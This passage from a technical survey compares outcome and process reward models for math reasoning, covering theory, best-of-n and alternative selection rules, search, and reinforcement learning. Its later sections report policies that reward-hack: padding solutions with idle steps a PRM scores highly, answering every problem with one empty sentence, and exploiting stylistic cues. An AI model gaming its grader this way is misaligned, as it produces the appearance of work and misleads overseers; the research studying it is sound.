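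Labelling may contribute to the problem as well. PRM800K stops at the first error, so its labels contain nothing about what happens if the policy notices the mistake and fixes it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, designed a PRM that allows for repairs. For each step t, it predicts a chance α that the step breaks valid reasoning and a chance β that it repairs reasoning that was broken. If v(t) is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

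v(t) = v(t − 1)(1 − α) + (1 − v(t − 1))β.

Suppose the reasoning starts valid and a step has a 90% chance of breaking it. The probability that the reasoning is valid drops to 0.1. If the next step has an 80% chance of repairing the damage and no chance of causing more, that probability rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. An ordinary PRM that took the minimum over steps would still score the solution 0.1.

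In this design, step labels train v(t) directly wherever they exist, and the outcome label trains the final v(t), which depends on every earlier α and β. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K, with three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one, and report better response selection than representative PRMs. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a step-scoring model from final-answer labels alone. It assumes that a solution is right only if every step is right, which is reasonable for short solutions but fails whenever a policy corrects its own mistake.

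### What outcome labels can teach in theory

If outcome labels contain enough information, better training methods might close the gap with step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a result of this kind under the assumption that a solution's outcome is the sum of hidden rewards for its H steps. A learner sees D solutions with only their outcomes and fits a reward to each step so that the sums match the outcomes as closely as possible. It can then use the fitted rewards as step labels.

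The theorem limits how wrong the fitted rewards can be about a *new* policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between the average reward they predict for that policy and its true average is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C log(|R|/δ) / D).

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct. C is the largest ratio, over all steps and their contexts, of a step's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the training solutions.

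Jia and colleagues show that the data needed to learn from outcomes depends on C, which compares steps instead of whole solutions. Outcome supervision therefore needs more data than process supervision by only a polynomial factor in H. Researchers had expected it to depend on a comparison of whole solutions, which would make learning from outcomes exponentially harder than learning from steps. For example, if a new policy is twice as likely to make each of ten choices, it is 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely to make all ten. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the training methods.

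This saving may not carry over to language models, because it requires different solutions to pass through the same situations, as different chess games can reach the same position. The context of a step in a written solution is normally all the text before it. The last step and its context therefore identify the whole solution, and C is as large as the factor for whole solutions. Step labels have the same problem, so the comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but both guarantees become weak for a policy that has moved far from the training data.

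Best-of-n selection makes no solution more than n times as likely as before, so C is at most n. Keeping the bound fixed therefore requires training data in proportion to n and to the cube of H, which is 1,000 for a ten-step solution. This is a worst-case bound, and the amount of data needed in practice may be far lower, but with a polynomial factor, step labels could still save a lot of data. The theorem is thus compatible with the small-scale results of Lightman and colleagues, in which step labels outperformed outcome labels on identical solutions.

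Jia and colleagues also show that, if rollouts are available, rewarding a step by how much it changes a policy's chance of success leads to an optimal policy, while rewarding it by the chance of success itself can lead to a worse one. Rollout labels estimate the chance of success, so a step in an easy problem can score well without contributing anything.

Later theory limits the equivalence. The theorem applies to a fixed set of existing solutions, whereas *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that gather their own data and identifies a fundamental separation between outcome feedback and per-step feedback. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a lower bound for fixed data, using a learner that faces two options at each of H steps. The better option earns Δ more, but the learner sees only one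 random label for the whole sequence, either 0 or H, whose expected value equals the total reward.

With ten steps and Δ = 0.1, choosing the better option at one step raises the average label by 0.1, while each label is either 0 or 10. Reducing the standard error of that comparison to 0.1 would take about 10,000 sequences. A learner that saw the reward for each step could tell the options apart after trying each once. Final-answer labels in mathematics are less noisy because the same solution always gets the same label, but they still combine the effects of all the steps, and the effect of one good step is harder to isolate in longer solutions.

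## Choosing the number of samples and the selection rule

A system that selects solutions with an imperfect reward model needs a number of samples, n, and a rule for choosing among them. In best-of-n, raising n makes the pool more likely to contain a correct solution, but it also makes the choice depend more on the reward model's highest scores. Most alternatives to best-of-n are designed to separate these two effects.

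### Setting n from held-out problems

The direct way to choose the number of samples, n, is to plot accuracy against n on problems with known answers that the reward model has not trained on, then take the smallest n whose accuracy is close to the best. Using the n at the measured peak takes more compute and usually gains little, because accuracy changes slowly near the peak. The final accuracy figure should come from a separate set of problems, since the highest point on a noisy curve tends to overstate the true accuracy.

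The chosen n is valid only for that policy, that reward model and that mix of problems. A simple model shows how far the peak can move. Suppose a share p of the policy's solutions to a problem are right, and a share q contain a flaw that makes the reward model score them above everything else. The remaining solutions are wrong and score below the right ones. Best-of-n then succeeds if the pool contains at least one right solution and no flawed one, which has probability

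(1 − q)^n − (1 − p − q)^n.

The table gives the peak n, with the accuracy at that n in brackets.

| Flawed solutions | p = 50% | p = 5% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1% | 9 (99%) | 77 (91%) | 358 (58%) |
| q = 0.01% | 13 (99.9%) | 122 (99%) | 785 (91%) |

The peak n depends much more on the difficulty of the problem than on the quality of the reward model. Making the flaw ten times rarer at most roughly doubles the peak n, while making right solutions ten times rarer multiplies it by 4 to 10. A new policy can change both p and q. If training makes the policy more accurate, the old n may be too large, and if it also changes the style of the solutions, the reward model may overrate different solutions.

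A single n is also a compromise between easy and hard problems. If half the problems have p = 50% and half have p = 0.5%, with q = 0.1% for all of them, the best single n is about 220, which gives an average accuracy of 67%. Using 9 samples on the easy problems and 358 on the hard ones would raise it to 79%. But this requires knowing how hard each problem is, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins for an individual prompt.

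With a fixed budget, drawing more samples can also leave less computation for grading. Iyengar tested this tradeoff with language-model judges, counting each judge call as equal to generating one solution. The method used a labelled pilot on half the problems to estimate how well each option worked, then applied the best option for each budget to the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell short of the best choice in hindsight.

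| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per solution | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per solution | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Choice based on the pilot | 0.06 | 0.02 |

A pilot can guide this choice well even when its forecasts are poor, because only the ranking of the options matters. In a test on MATH with a simulated grader, the largest forecasting error among the options averaged 11.1 points, but the chosen option was only 0.54 points below the best. Most of the error was common to all the options and so did not affect their ranking.

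### The top-scored solution or a vote

Voting relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer, while incorrect ones often reach different answers. A weighted vote adds up the scores of the solutions for each answer, picks the answer with the largest total, and returns its highest-scored solution.

Suppose a policy writes six solutions to the bird problem, where the right answer is 374 miles. One solution drops the minus sign and gets 446, and three leave out the northward flight and get 410. The scores are invented.

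| Answer | Scores | Highest score | Votes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 374 | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.85 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 410 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.75 |

Best-of-n returns 446 because the reward model overrates the one solution with that answer. A plain majority vote returns 410, the most common wrong answer. The weighted vote returns 374 because a single solution can add at most 1 to an answer's total, however much the reward model overrates it.

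In a weighted vote, each answer's share of the total score approaches a fixed value as n grows. That value is proportional to how often the policy gives the answer times the average score of the solutions that give it. Overrated solutions therefore cannot decide the vote at large n unless they are common, but correct solutions can also be too rare to win. A correct answer that appears once in 1,000 samples beats a wrong answer that appears once in ten only if its average score is more than 100 times higher. Best-of-n, by contrast, needs only one correct solution with the top score.

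Uesato and colleagues found that weighted voting lowered the error on GSM8K by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scored of 96 solutions. The gain was slightly larger for policies trained with reinforcement learning. Lightman and colleagues tried weighted voting with their strong PRM on MATH and saw no noticeable improvement, probably because a strong PRM gives most wrong solutions very low scores, so the top-scored solution and the weighted vote usually agree.

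As a compromise, Cobbe and colleagues took an unweighted majority vote among only the top-scored solutions. The vote worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 samples and with about the top 30 of 3,200. The best number of solutions to include thus grew much more slowly than n, and its share of the pool fell from 3–5% to about 1%. In the bird example, a vote among the top three also returns 374.

All these votes need final answers that a program can match exactly, so they don't work for proofs or explanations. They also do little about unsound solutions, because even when the right answer wins, the system returns the solution that the reward model scores highest, and that solution's reasoning may be faulty.

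### Choosing at random in favour of high scores

Some selection rules work without matching answers by making higher-scoring solutions more likely, but not certain, to be chosen. *Soft best-of-n* picks one of the n solutions at random, with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the solution's score. With λ = 0, every solution is equally likely, and as λ grows, the rule approaches best-of-n. In the bird example, the chance of choosing a right solution is 33% with λ = 0, 51% with λ = 4 and 16% with λ = 20. If λ is fixed, the rule's reliance on the top score stays limited as n grows.

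Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose an algorithm called HedgeTune for choosing λ, or n in the case of best-of-n. It takes a set of solutions with both reward-model scores and true scores, and converts each reward-model score to its percentile u among the policy's solutions. It then looks for the setting at which a small increase no longer changes the expected true reward. For best-of-n, with s(u) as the true reward at percentile u, the condition is

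∫ s(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This is the point where the accuracy curve is flat, so the method needs the same labelled data as plotting the curve.

The method relies on a theorem that the expected true reward under best-of-n either always moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, and in that form it is false. Take the earlier example, in which accuracy peaks at 86% with 43 samples because the top 0.1% of solutions are right only 20% of the time. Now suppose that the top one in a million solutions are always right. Accuracy still peaks near n = 43 and falls to 21% at n = 10,000, but it rises to almost 100% by n = 10 million. The curve has at most one turning point if the chance of being right changes direction at most once as the score rises. This may often be true in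 practice, but a developer should look at the whole curve before trusting an algorithm that finds one flat point.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the rules on general instructions, using 12,600 responses per prompt and treating a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. Where the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where the small reward model's scores conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores those scores. The later conference version of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports that tuning these settings also reduces reward hacking in mathematics.

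They also introduce *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and applies best-of-n with that many samples. It has one setting instead of two and comes very close to the highest reward-model score possible for a given KL divergence. Its accuracy is an average of best-of-n accuracies over different values of n, so it can't exceed the accuracy of the best fixed n.

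### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues limit trust in high scores more strictly. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows.

1. Sample N solutions and score them.
2. Find the cut-off c at which the average of max(r − c, 0) over the pool equals a chosen constant β.
3. Go through sampled solutions one at a time, accepting each with probability (r − c)/(R − c), where R is the highest possible score. Solutions below the cut-off have no chance.
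4. Return the first accepted solution.

A larger β lowers the cut-off and makes selection more conservative. In the bird example, β = 0.2 gives a cut-off of about 0.47, so only the three highest-scored solutions can be selected. The overrated one is selected 40% of the time and the two correct ones together 60%. The weights grow linearly with the score, whereas those of soft best-of-n grow exponentially. No solution becomes more than (R − c)/β times as likely as it was under the policy, however large N is.

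The guarantee depends on the typical error of the reward model. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the truth, averaged over the policy's solutions. Suppose solutions are simply right or wrong, and the policy is right with probability p. If n is at least 1/p, best-of-n falls short of perfect accuracy by at most a constant times

e^(−np) + ε√n.

The first term reflects the chance that no sample is right, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term reflects the loss from overoptimization, and it grows with n. Best-of-n can make a rare solution up to n times as likely, and the reward model's average error is a poor measure of its error on such solutions. With ε = 0.1, the second term reaches 1 at n = 100, so the guarantee soon becomes useless.

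For pessimistic selection with the best β, the corresponding limit is a constant times ε/√p and does not get worse as N grows. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can improve on this limit by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Reaching it requires setting β to about ε√p, but a developer usually knows neither ε nor p for a new problem.

When the true reward depends only on whether the answer is right, best-of-n with the best n comes close to the same limit, which may explain why the two methods often performed alike in the experiments. Huang and colleagues expect a larger difference when the true reward is more refined, for example if it also depends on whether a proof is correct. In general, even with the best n, best-of-n's worst-case shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3).

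The policy, a small model called Phi-3-Mini, generated 20,000 solutions per problem, and the methods were compared with a budget of 8,192 samples. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the policy alone.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
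| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The only large, clear difference is with OASST on GSM8K, where best-of-n did worse than a single sample and pessimistic selection did not. The margins of error are about 1 on GSM8K and 4 on MATH, so most of the other differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues report its best β but fix best-of-n at 8,192 samples. With a smaller n, best-of-n with OASST also did better than a single sample.

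The choice of reward model mattered more than the selection rule. On GSM8K, replacing OASST with ArmoRM raised the best-of-n result by almost 19 points, while keeping OASST and switching to pessimistic selection raised it by 6.5. Pessimistic selection is therefore most useful as a safeguard when the reward model is weak or the right n is unknown.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble helps if its members make different mistakes. In the earlier example of a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, a grader that accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones has a ceiling of 50%. If two such graders must both accept a solution and their errors are independent, together they accept 81% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones, and the ceiling rises to 90%. If they always make the same errors, the ceiling stays at 50%.

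Real graders share many of their errors. On average, Iyengar's eight judges accepted about half of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six judges, whereas about 15% would have if the judges' errors had been independent.

Combining different kinds of grader can still work well. Weaver, an ensemble of weak graders, gives each solution one combined score. On MATH-500, choosing the solution with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy with 4 to 64 samples, while selection by the judges reached about 81%. On GPQA, the same method reached only about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. An ensemble therefore needs the same held-out test as a single reward model.

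*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) instead combines reward models and language models in a weighted sum of their log-scores, and calibrates the weights on a small set of solutions with verified results. The calibrated ensemble kept improving with more samples and outperformed best-of-n with various reward models. The results again depended heavily on how correlated the models' errors were.

### Declining to answer

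Abstention keeps the selection rule but discards the answers most likely to be wrong. In the GSM8K experiment by Uesato and colleagues, declining to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest winning scores reduced the PRM system's error from 14.1% to 2.7%. Declining 50% reduced it to 1.5%.

In these figures, the first cut-off declines 30 of every 100 problems, which avoids about 12 wrong answers but gives up about 18 right ones. The stricter cut-off declines 20 more, which avoids only about one more wrong answer and gives up 19 more right ones. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, the first cut-off raises the score when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 points. The stricter cut-off scores higher than the first only when a wrong answer loses more than about 16 points.

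Overoptimization weakens this safeguard. The highest score in the pool rises with n, so a cut-off that suits 10 samples will reject too few answers at 1,000. A wrong solution that the reward model badly overrates will also pass almost any cut-off, as the 446 solution does, scoring 0.95. In that case, a low share of the weighted vote is a better warning, because few other solutions reach the same answer.

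Rejecting low-scored solutions can also hurt when there are few others to choose from. In Iyengar's test on software fixes, accepting only fixes that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1% with one attempt per issue. The best policy used no cut-off with one attempt, a lenient cut-off with two, and a stricter cut-off with four or more.

### Whole solutions or one step at a time

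Stepwise selection applies the grader while the policy is still generating a solution. The policy proposes several versions of the next step, the grader keeps the best, and the policy continues from there. A PRM suits this because it scores each step, but an ORM's score for a partial solution can also work. Stepwise selection can drop a bad start early instead of using compute to finish it.

When the grader selects among candidates at every step, selection pressure accumulates. Choosing the best of eight candidates moves the distribution by up to log 8 − 7/8 = 1.2 nats. Over a four-step solution, the total can reach 4.8 nats, close to the 5.0 nats at which accuracy peaked in Cobbe et al. Best-of-8 on complete solutions requires about the same amount of generated text but moves the distribution by at most 1.2 nats. The stepwise figure is lower when several candidates are identical, as short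 arithmetic steps often are.

A search that selects after each step also cannot recover a path it discards by mistake. If the grader keeps a promising path 95% of the time at each step, only about 60% of such paths remain after ten steps. In early experiments on GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues found that selecting after each step gave an error rate one to two percentage points higher than selecting among complete solutions.

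Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested beam search, which keeps b partial solutions at a time. At each step, the policy wrote eight continuations of each, and the grader kept the best b of the 8b candidates. They used two 7-billion-parameter policies, and the grader was either an ORM or a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd rollout labels. They compared the coverage of the b finished solutions with that of b independent samples.

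Search did better than independent sampling when the number of finished solutions, b, was 1, but worse when it was 32. With the PRM on GSM8K, search was more than 20 points ahead at b = 1, had fallen behind by the time b reached 16, and was about 5 points behind at b = 32. On MATH at b = 32, it was about 20 points behind with the ORM and nearly 30 behind with the PRM. The table shows the difference in coverage between search and independent sampling for one of the policies, by MATH difficulty level.

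| Grader and b | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM, b = 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| PRM, b = 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| ORM, b = 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, b = 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

At b = 1, search helped most on moderately difficult problems, which Yu and colleagues note is consistent with Snell and colleagues (2024). At b = 32, search generally did more harm on harder problems, although an efficient search would be most valuable there.

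The comparison favors search because it counts only finished solutions. With eight candidates per step, search at b = 1 produces roughly as much text as eight complete solutions, so some of its early lead comes from extra computation. At b = 32, it produces about as much text as 256 solutions and still covers fewer problems than 32 independent samples. Coverage doesn't measure the accuracy of the final choice, though. Search could solve fewer problems at least once but leave a higher share of correct solutions in the pool, which would make it easier to choose a correct one.

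The PRM fell further behind than the ORM did on MATH, so these results provide no evidence that step labels protect a search from the grader's mistakes. But they are weak evidence against step labels in general, because Yu and colleagues suspect that noise in the Math-Shepherd labels hurt the PRM's performance, and they trained the policies for the two graders on different solutions.

To find out why search failed, they gave the partial solutions hard rollout labels, counting one as promising if any rollout from it reached the right answer. ORM-guided searches usually failed because of selection. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the policy had written promising candidates and the ORM had discarded them all. When they increased the number of candidates at the first step, up to 256, the rate at which the graders kept a promising one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

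Two changes made the ORM's selections more reliable. The first was to choose candidates at random but with a preference for high scores, as in soft best-of-n. This kept a promising candidate more often in every setting, by up to 6 percentage points on MATH. The second was to complete each candidate once and have the same ORM score the finished solution. Using that score alone improved selection on MATH by 1.7 points, but averaging it with the unfinished solution's score made selection slightly worse than before.

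## Reinforcement learning against outcome and process reward models

Best-of-n can make a solution at most n times as likely as it was under the original policy. Reinforcement learning can train the policy to write solutions that it would almost never have produced before. The reward model then has to grade text unlike its training data, and its mistakes on that text affect the policy's next updates.

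Gao and colleagues trained policies to maximize the average of a reward with three parts:

w · (final-answer reward) + α · (sum of step rewards) − β · log(π(s)/π₀(s)).

The final-answer reward is 1 if the solution passes the final-answer check and 0 otherwise. The step rewards are a PRM's scores. π(s) and π₀(s) are the probabilities of solution s under the current policy and the original policy. The last term therefore averages to β times the KL divergence and penalizes the policy for moving away from the original policy. The weights were w = 5, α = 1 and β = 0.1.

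Let R(s) be the total reward before the penalty. By a standard result, the policy that maximizes the objective writes each solution s with probability proportional to π₀(s) · e^(R(s)/β). With β = 0.1, the penalty still lets one extra point of reward multiply a solution's odds against any other by e^10, or about 22,000.

Suppose the original policy adds an idle line, such as a restatement of the problem, one time in 1,000, and the PRM scores that line 0.95. The extra reward multiplies the odds of the longer solution by e^9.5, or about 13,000, which more than offsets the line's rarity. The same is true of each further idle line, so the best policy under this objective keeps adding them until it reaches the length limit.

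### Five rounds of expert iteration

Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning that alternates between selecting good solutions and fine-tuning the policy on them. In the ORM version, the policy wrote 96 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and the highest-scoring one went into the fine-tuning data. In the PRM version, the policy wrote 96 candidates for each step and continued from the highest-scoring one. A third version used no reward model and kept a randomly chosen solution with a correct final answer.

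The table gives the percentage of test problems answered incorrectly. The single answer comes from always choosing the most probable next token. Both votes use 96 samples, and the weighted vote uses the PRM in the first and last rows and the ORM in the other two.

| Training | Single answer | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions only | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.1 |
| Then final-answer check | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
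| Then ORM | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| Then PRM | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

With the weighted vote, ORM and PRM training differ by about three problems out of 1,319. With single answers, ORM training solves about 42 more problems. This is weak evidence against step labels, because each figure comes from one training run and only the PRM version used step-by-step selection, which had done slightly worse in early tests.

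After ORM training, 3.4% of right answers contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% after PRM training, a difference far smaller than the disagreement between annotators. Results were clearer for a policy that started with five worked examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning on human-written solutions. When the final-answer check selected its training data, 12.4% of its right answers contained a wrong step, even with an ORM selecting the final solutions. The share fell to 5.5% when the ORM also selected the training data. This fits the finding that an ORM's scores track the correctness of steps, and shows that training on a learned score can improve reasoning that the final-answer check does not assess.

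Neither reward model shows signs of overoptimization in this experiment, but overoptimization could easily have gone undetected. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds and reported the one with the lowest error on the test problems. If accuracy had peaked in the second round and then fallen, they would have reported the second round's result. The procedure also limited how far the policy could drift, because every round of fine-tuning restarted from the same parameters and stopped early.

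Some evidence suggests that the policies had not learned to exploit their reward models. Weighting the votes by the ORM's scores still cut the ORM-trained policy's error from 17.8% to 12.7%. If the policy had learned to exploit the ORM, those scores would have been much less useful for picking out right answers.

### Adding learned rewards to the final-answer check

Gao and colleagues optimized harder, training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with PPO for up to five epochs and testing it on MATH. Every run included the final-answer check in the reward. The PRM was trained on hard rollout labels, with eight rollouts per step from a 7-billion-parameter completer.

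| Reward | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, random sample |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Final-answer check | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Check and ORM | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Check and PRM, epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Check and normalized PRM, epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Check and normalized PRM, epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |

Adding the ORM made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that it adds nothing when the exact answer is available, because it only estimates what the answer check already measures. Adding the PRM cut accuracy to 11.16%, less than half its level before any training. That figure is from the first epoch, which they reported because later epochs were much worse.

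The policy had learned to pad its solutions. When asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, …, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula" without doing any of these things, and the PRM scored each at 0.96 or higher. Later steps were a single word, such as "nothing", or an emoji. The solution earned a total reward of 146. Since a step can earn at most 1 and a right answer at most 5, it must have had more than 140 steps.

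Rollout labels help explain the high scores for the early steps. A completer can still solve the problem after reading "Understand pattern", so such a step is labeled "good". The PRM correctly gave the later steps low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, but they still increased the total reward because it was a sum of the step scores.

The invented scores for the bird problem show how padding can outweigh the final answer. With the weights of Gao and colleagues, the correct four-step solution earns 8.70, with 5 for its answer and 3.70 for its steps. The solution with the wrong answer, 446, earns 3.62. Adding six idle lines at 0.95 each would raise its score to 9.32, above the correct solution. Padding a correct solution would earn even more, but if a policy can gain 100 points by padding, the 5 points for a correct answer add little to its reward.

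Normalizing the step scores, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, removes the reward for an idle step with an average score, but not for one that scores above average. Normalization delayed the failure but did not prevent it. Accuracy fell from close to 30% after the second epoch to 12% after the fifth, a clear case of overoptimization.

The contrast between the ORM and the PRM may be due more to how often each gave rewards than to how each was trained. The ORM gave one score per solution, worth at most 1 if it had the same weight as the PRM's scores. Even with the maximum ORM score, a wrong solution would have received less reward than any correct one, so the policy had little incentive to exploit the ORM. The PRM gave a reward at every step, with no limit on the total. Training with the same PRM was also stable once Gao and colleagues capped its scores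 and took differences between them, which supports this reading.

### Training on an outcome reward model alone

A fairer test of an ORM removes the final-answer check, so that the policy's only way to earn reward is to please the ORM. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) comes close to this. It introduced GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of solutions to each problem and judges each solution against the others. If r is a solution's reward, its training signal is

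(r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

A 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 64 solutions to each of about 144,000 questions, and a learned reward model scored them. The policy's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, and also rose on two Chinese-language benchmarks. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) classifies the reward model as an ORM. This classification is not quite certain, because the reward model's training data followed the Math-Shepherd method, which labels steps.

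These gains show that a learned reward can improve a policy substantially before any decline. *DeepSeekMath* also describes two precautions against a decline. It uses a KL penalty, and it retrains the reward model on the current policy's solutions, mixed with 10% of older data, because the old reward model may no longer suit the policy.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared ORM-guided training with training on the final-answer check. Training started from either a pretrained Llama-2 model or a version fine-tuned on human-written solutions, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The table gives single-answer accuracy on GSM8K.

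| Start and algorithm | Model | Before | Final-answer check | ORM-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, PPO | 7B | 41% | 44% | 46% |
| Fine-tuned, PPO | 13B | 48% | 51% | 51% |
| Pretrained, PPO | 7B | 5% | 32% | 29% |
| Pretrained, PPO | 13B | 3% | 41% | 38% |
| Pretrained, expert iteration | 7B | 5% | 31% | 28% |
| Pretrained, expert iteration | 13B | 3% | 40% | 37% |

When training started from the fine-tuned model, the ORM did as well as the final-answer check or slightly better. When it started from the pretrained model, the ORM ended three points lower in all four comparisons. There the ORM-guided policies learned faster at first and then fell behind, as expected from an informative but inaccurate reward. Every ORM-guided policy still finished well above its starting point, so Gao and colleagues overstate the result when they cite these experiments as showing that PPO on a reward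 model alone makes performance degenerate.

Giving the ORM's feedback throughout the solution instead of only at the end changed PPO accuracy by at most one point. Frequent rewards from a learned model therefore do not always lead to the collapse that Gao and colleagues saw with their PRM.

Havrilla and colleagues trained with PPO for 4,000 steps and kept the version that did best on a validation set, so a late decline could have gone unreported, as in the experiment by Uesato and colleagues. They also needed a KL penalty to stop the policy from collapsing after the first hundred or so updates, though they attributed the collapse to the unusual text format of the solutions rather than to the ORM.

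Reinforcement learning hardly moved the policies beyond what they could already do. Light fine-tuning alone gave 76% coverage with 96 samples. PPO starting from the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model raised this to 77% with the final-answer check and 79% with the ORM. The ORM was thus grading mostly familiar solutions, which plausibly explains why training did not expose serious flaws in it.

*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison of ORMs and PRMs without a final-answer reward, but also the weakest. It trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy using PPO, with either an ORM or a PRM as the grader. Both graders had 300 million parameters and learned from PRM800K. The ORM's label was whether the solution contained any incorrect step, so it too depended on human step labels. Each solution received one score at the end, which for the PRM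 was the average, product, maximum or minimum of the step scores.

The ORM raised accuracy on MATH by a relative 18% or so but did not help on GSM8K. Using the PRM's maximum step score as the reward raised GSM8K accuracy by 33%, and using the product of the step scores also helped there, but every version of the PRM lowered accuracy on MATH. These changes are small in absolute terms. Pan and colleagues tested on about 500 MATH problems, and the absolute accuracies they give for side experiments are between 0.5% and 2.6%. Even at 5% accuracy, an 18% relative gain would be fewer than five problems. The maximum's better performance on GSM8K is also odd, since it ignores every step but one.

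### Training on a process reward model alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that policies can exploit PRMs. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 2024 AIME problems, using only a PRM's score as the reward. One run used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B's score for the last step of each solution, and the other used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's lowest step score.

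In the Skywork run, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that looked like mathematics but were wrong. In the Qwen run, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Neither run added up step scores, so a PRM can be exploited even when padding earns nothing. Scoring by the worst step instead made it safest to make no mathematical claims, since any claim could contain a mistake and lower the minimum. The PRM judged the opening sentence correctly, since it contains no error, but the reward did not require the policy to solve the problem.

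Another of their tests helps to explain this. When they removed the question and left only the solution, the Qwen PRM's score fell by just 0.07 on average. A PRM that depends so little on the question can check whether steps are consistent with one another but can hardly assess whether they make progress. The same PRM detected changed numbers well, and its score fell by 0.85 on average when they were present. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency instead of checking reasoning. That describes the Skywork run better than the Qwen run, where the PRM could detect errors but the policy produced none.

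To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, the researchers had GPT-4o reword the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The PRM gave the original policy's solutions an average score of 0.246 and the trained policy's solutions 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rewording. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%, and the researchers attribute that share to style.

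The remaining 57% survived rewording, but it does not measure better reasoning. The policy almost never solved the problems it trained on, so much of the 57% may come from mathematical content that the PRM wrongly rewarded. The 43% is approximate because the comparison doesn't include reworded solutions from the original policy. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered their scores from a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that the missing control would not change the result much. In separate tests, strings of tokens chosen to raise the score could make some PRMs give high scores to flawed solutions, though others were robust to them.

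The choice of problems made reward hacking especially likely. A policy this small can solve hardly any AIME problems, so nearly all the solutions in a GRPO group are wrong. If the reward were the final-answer check, the policy would learn nothing from a group of wrong solutions, because all would earn zero and none would beat the average. A PRM still scores some wrong solutions higher than others, and the policy learns whatever distinguishes them. On problems the policy solved half the time, correct reasoning might have been an easier way to raise the score.

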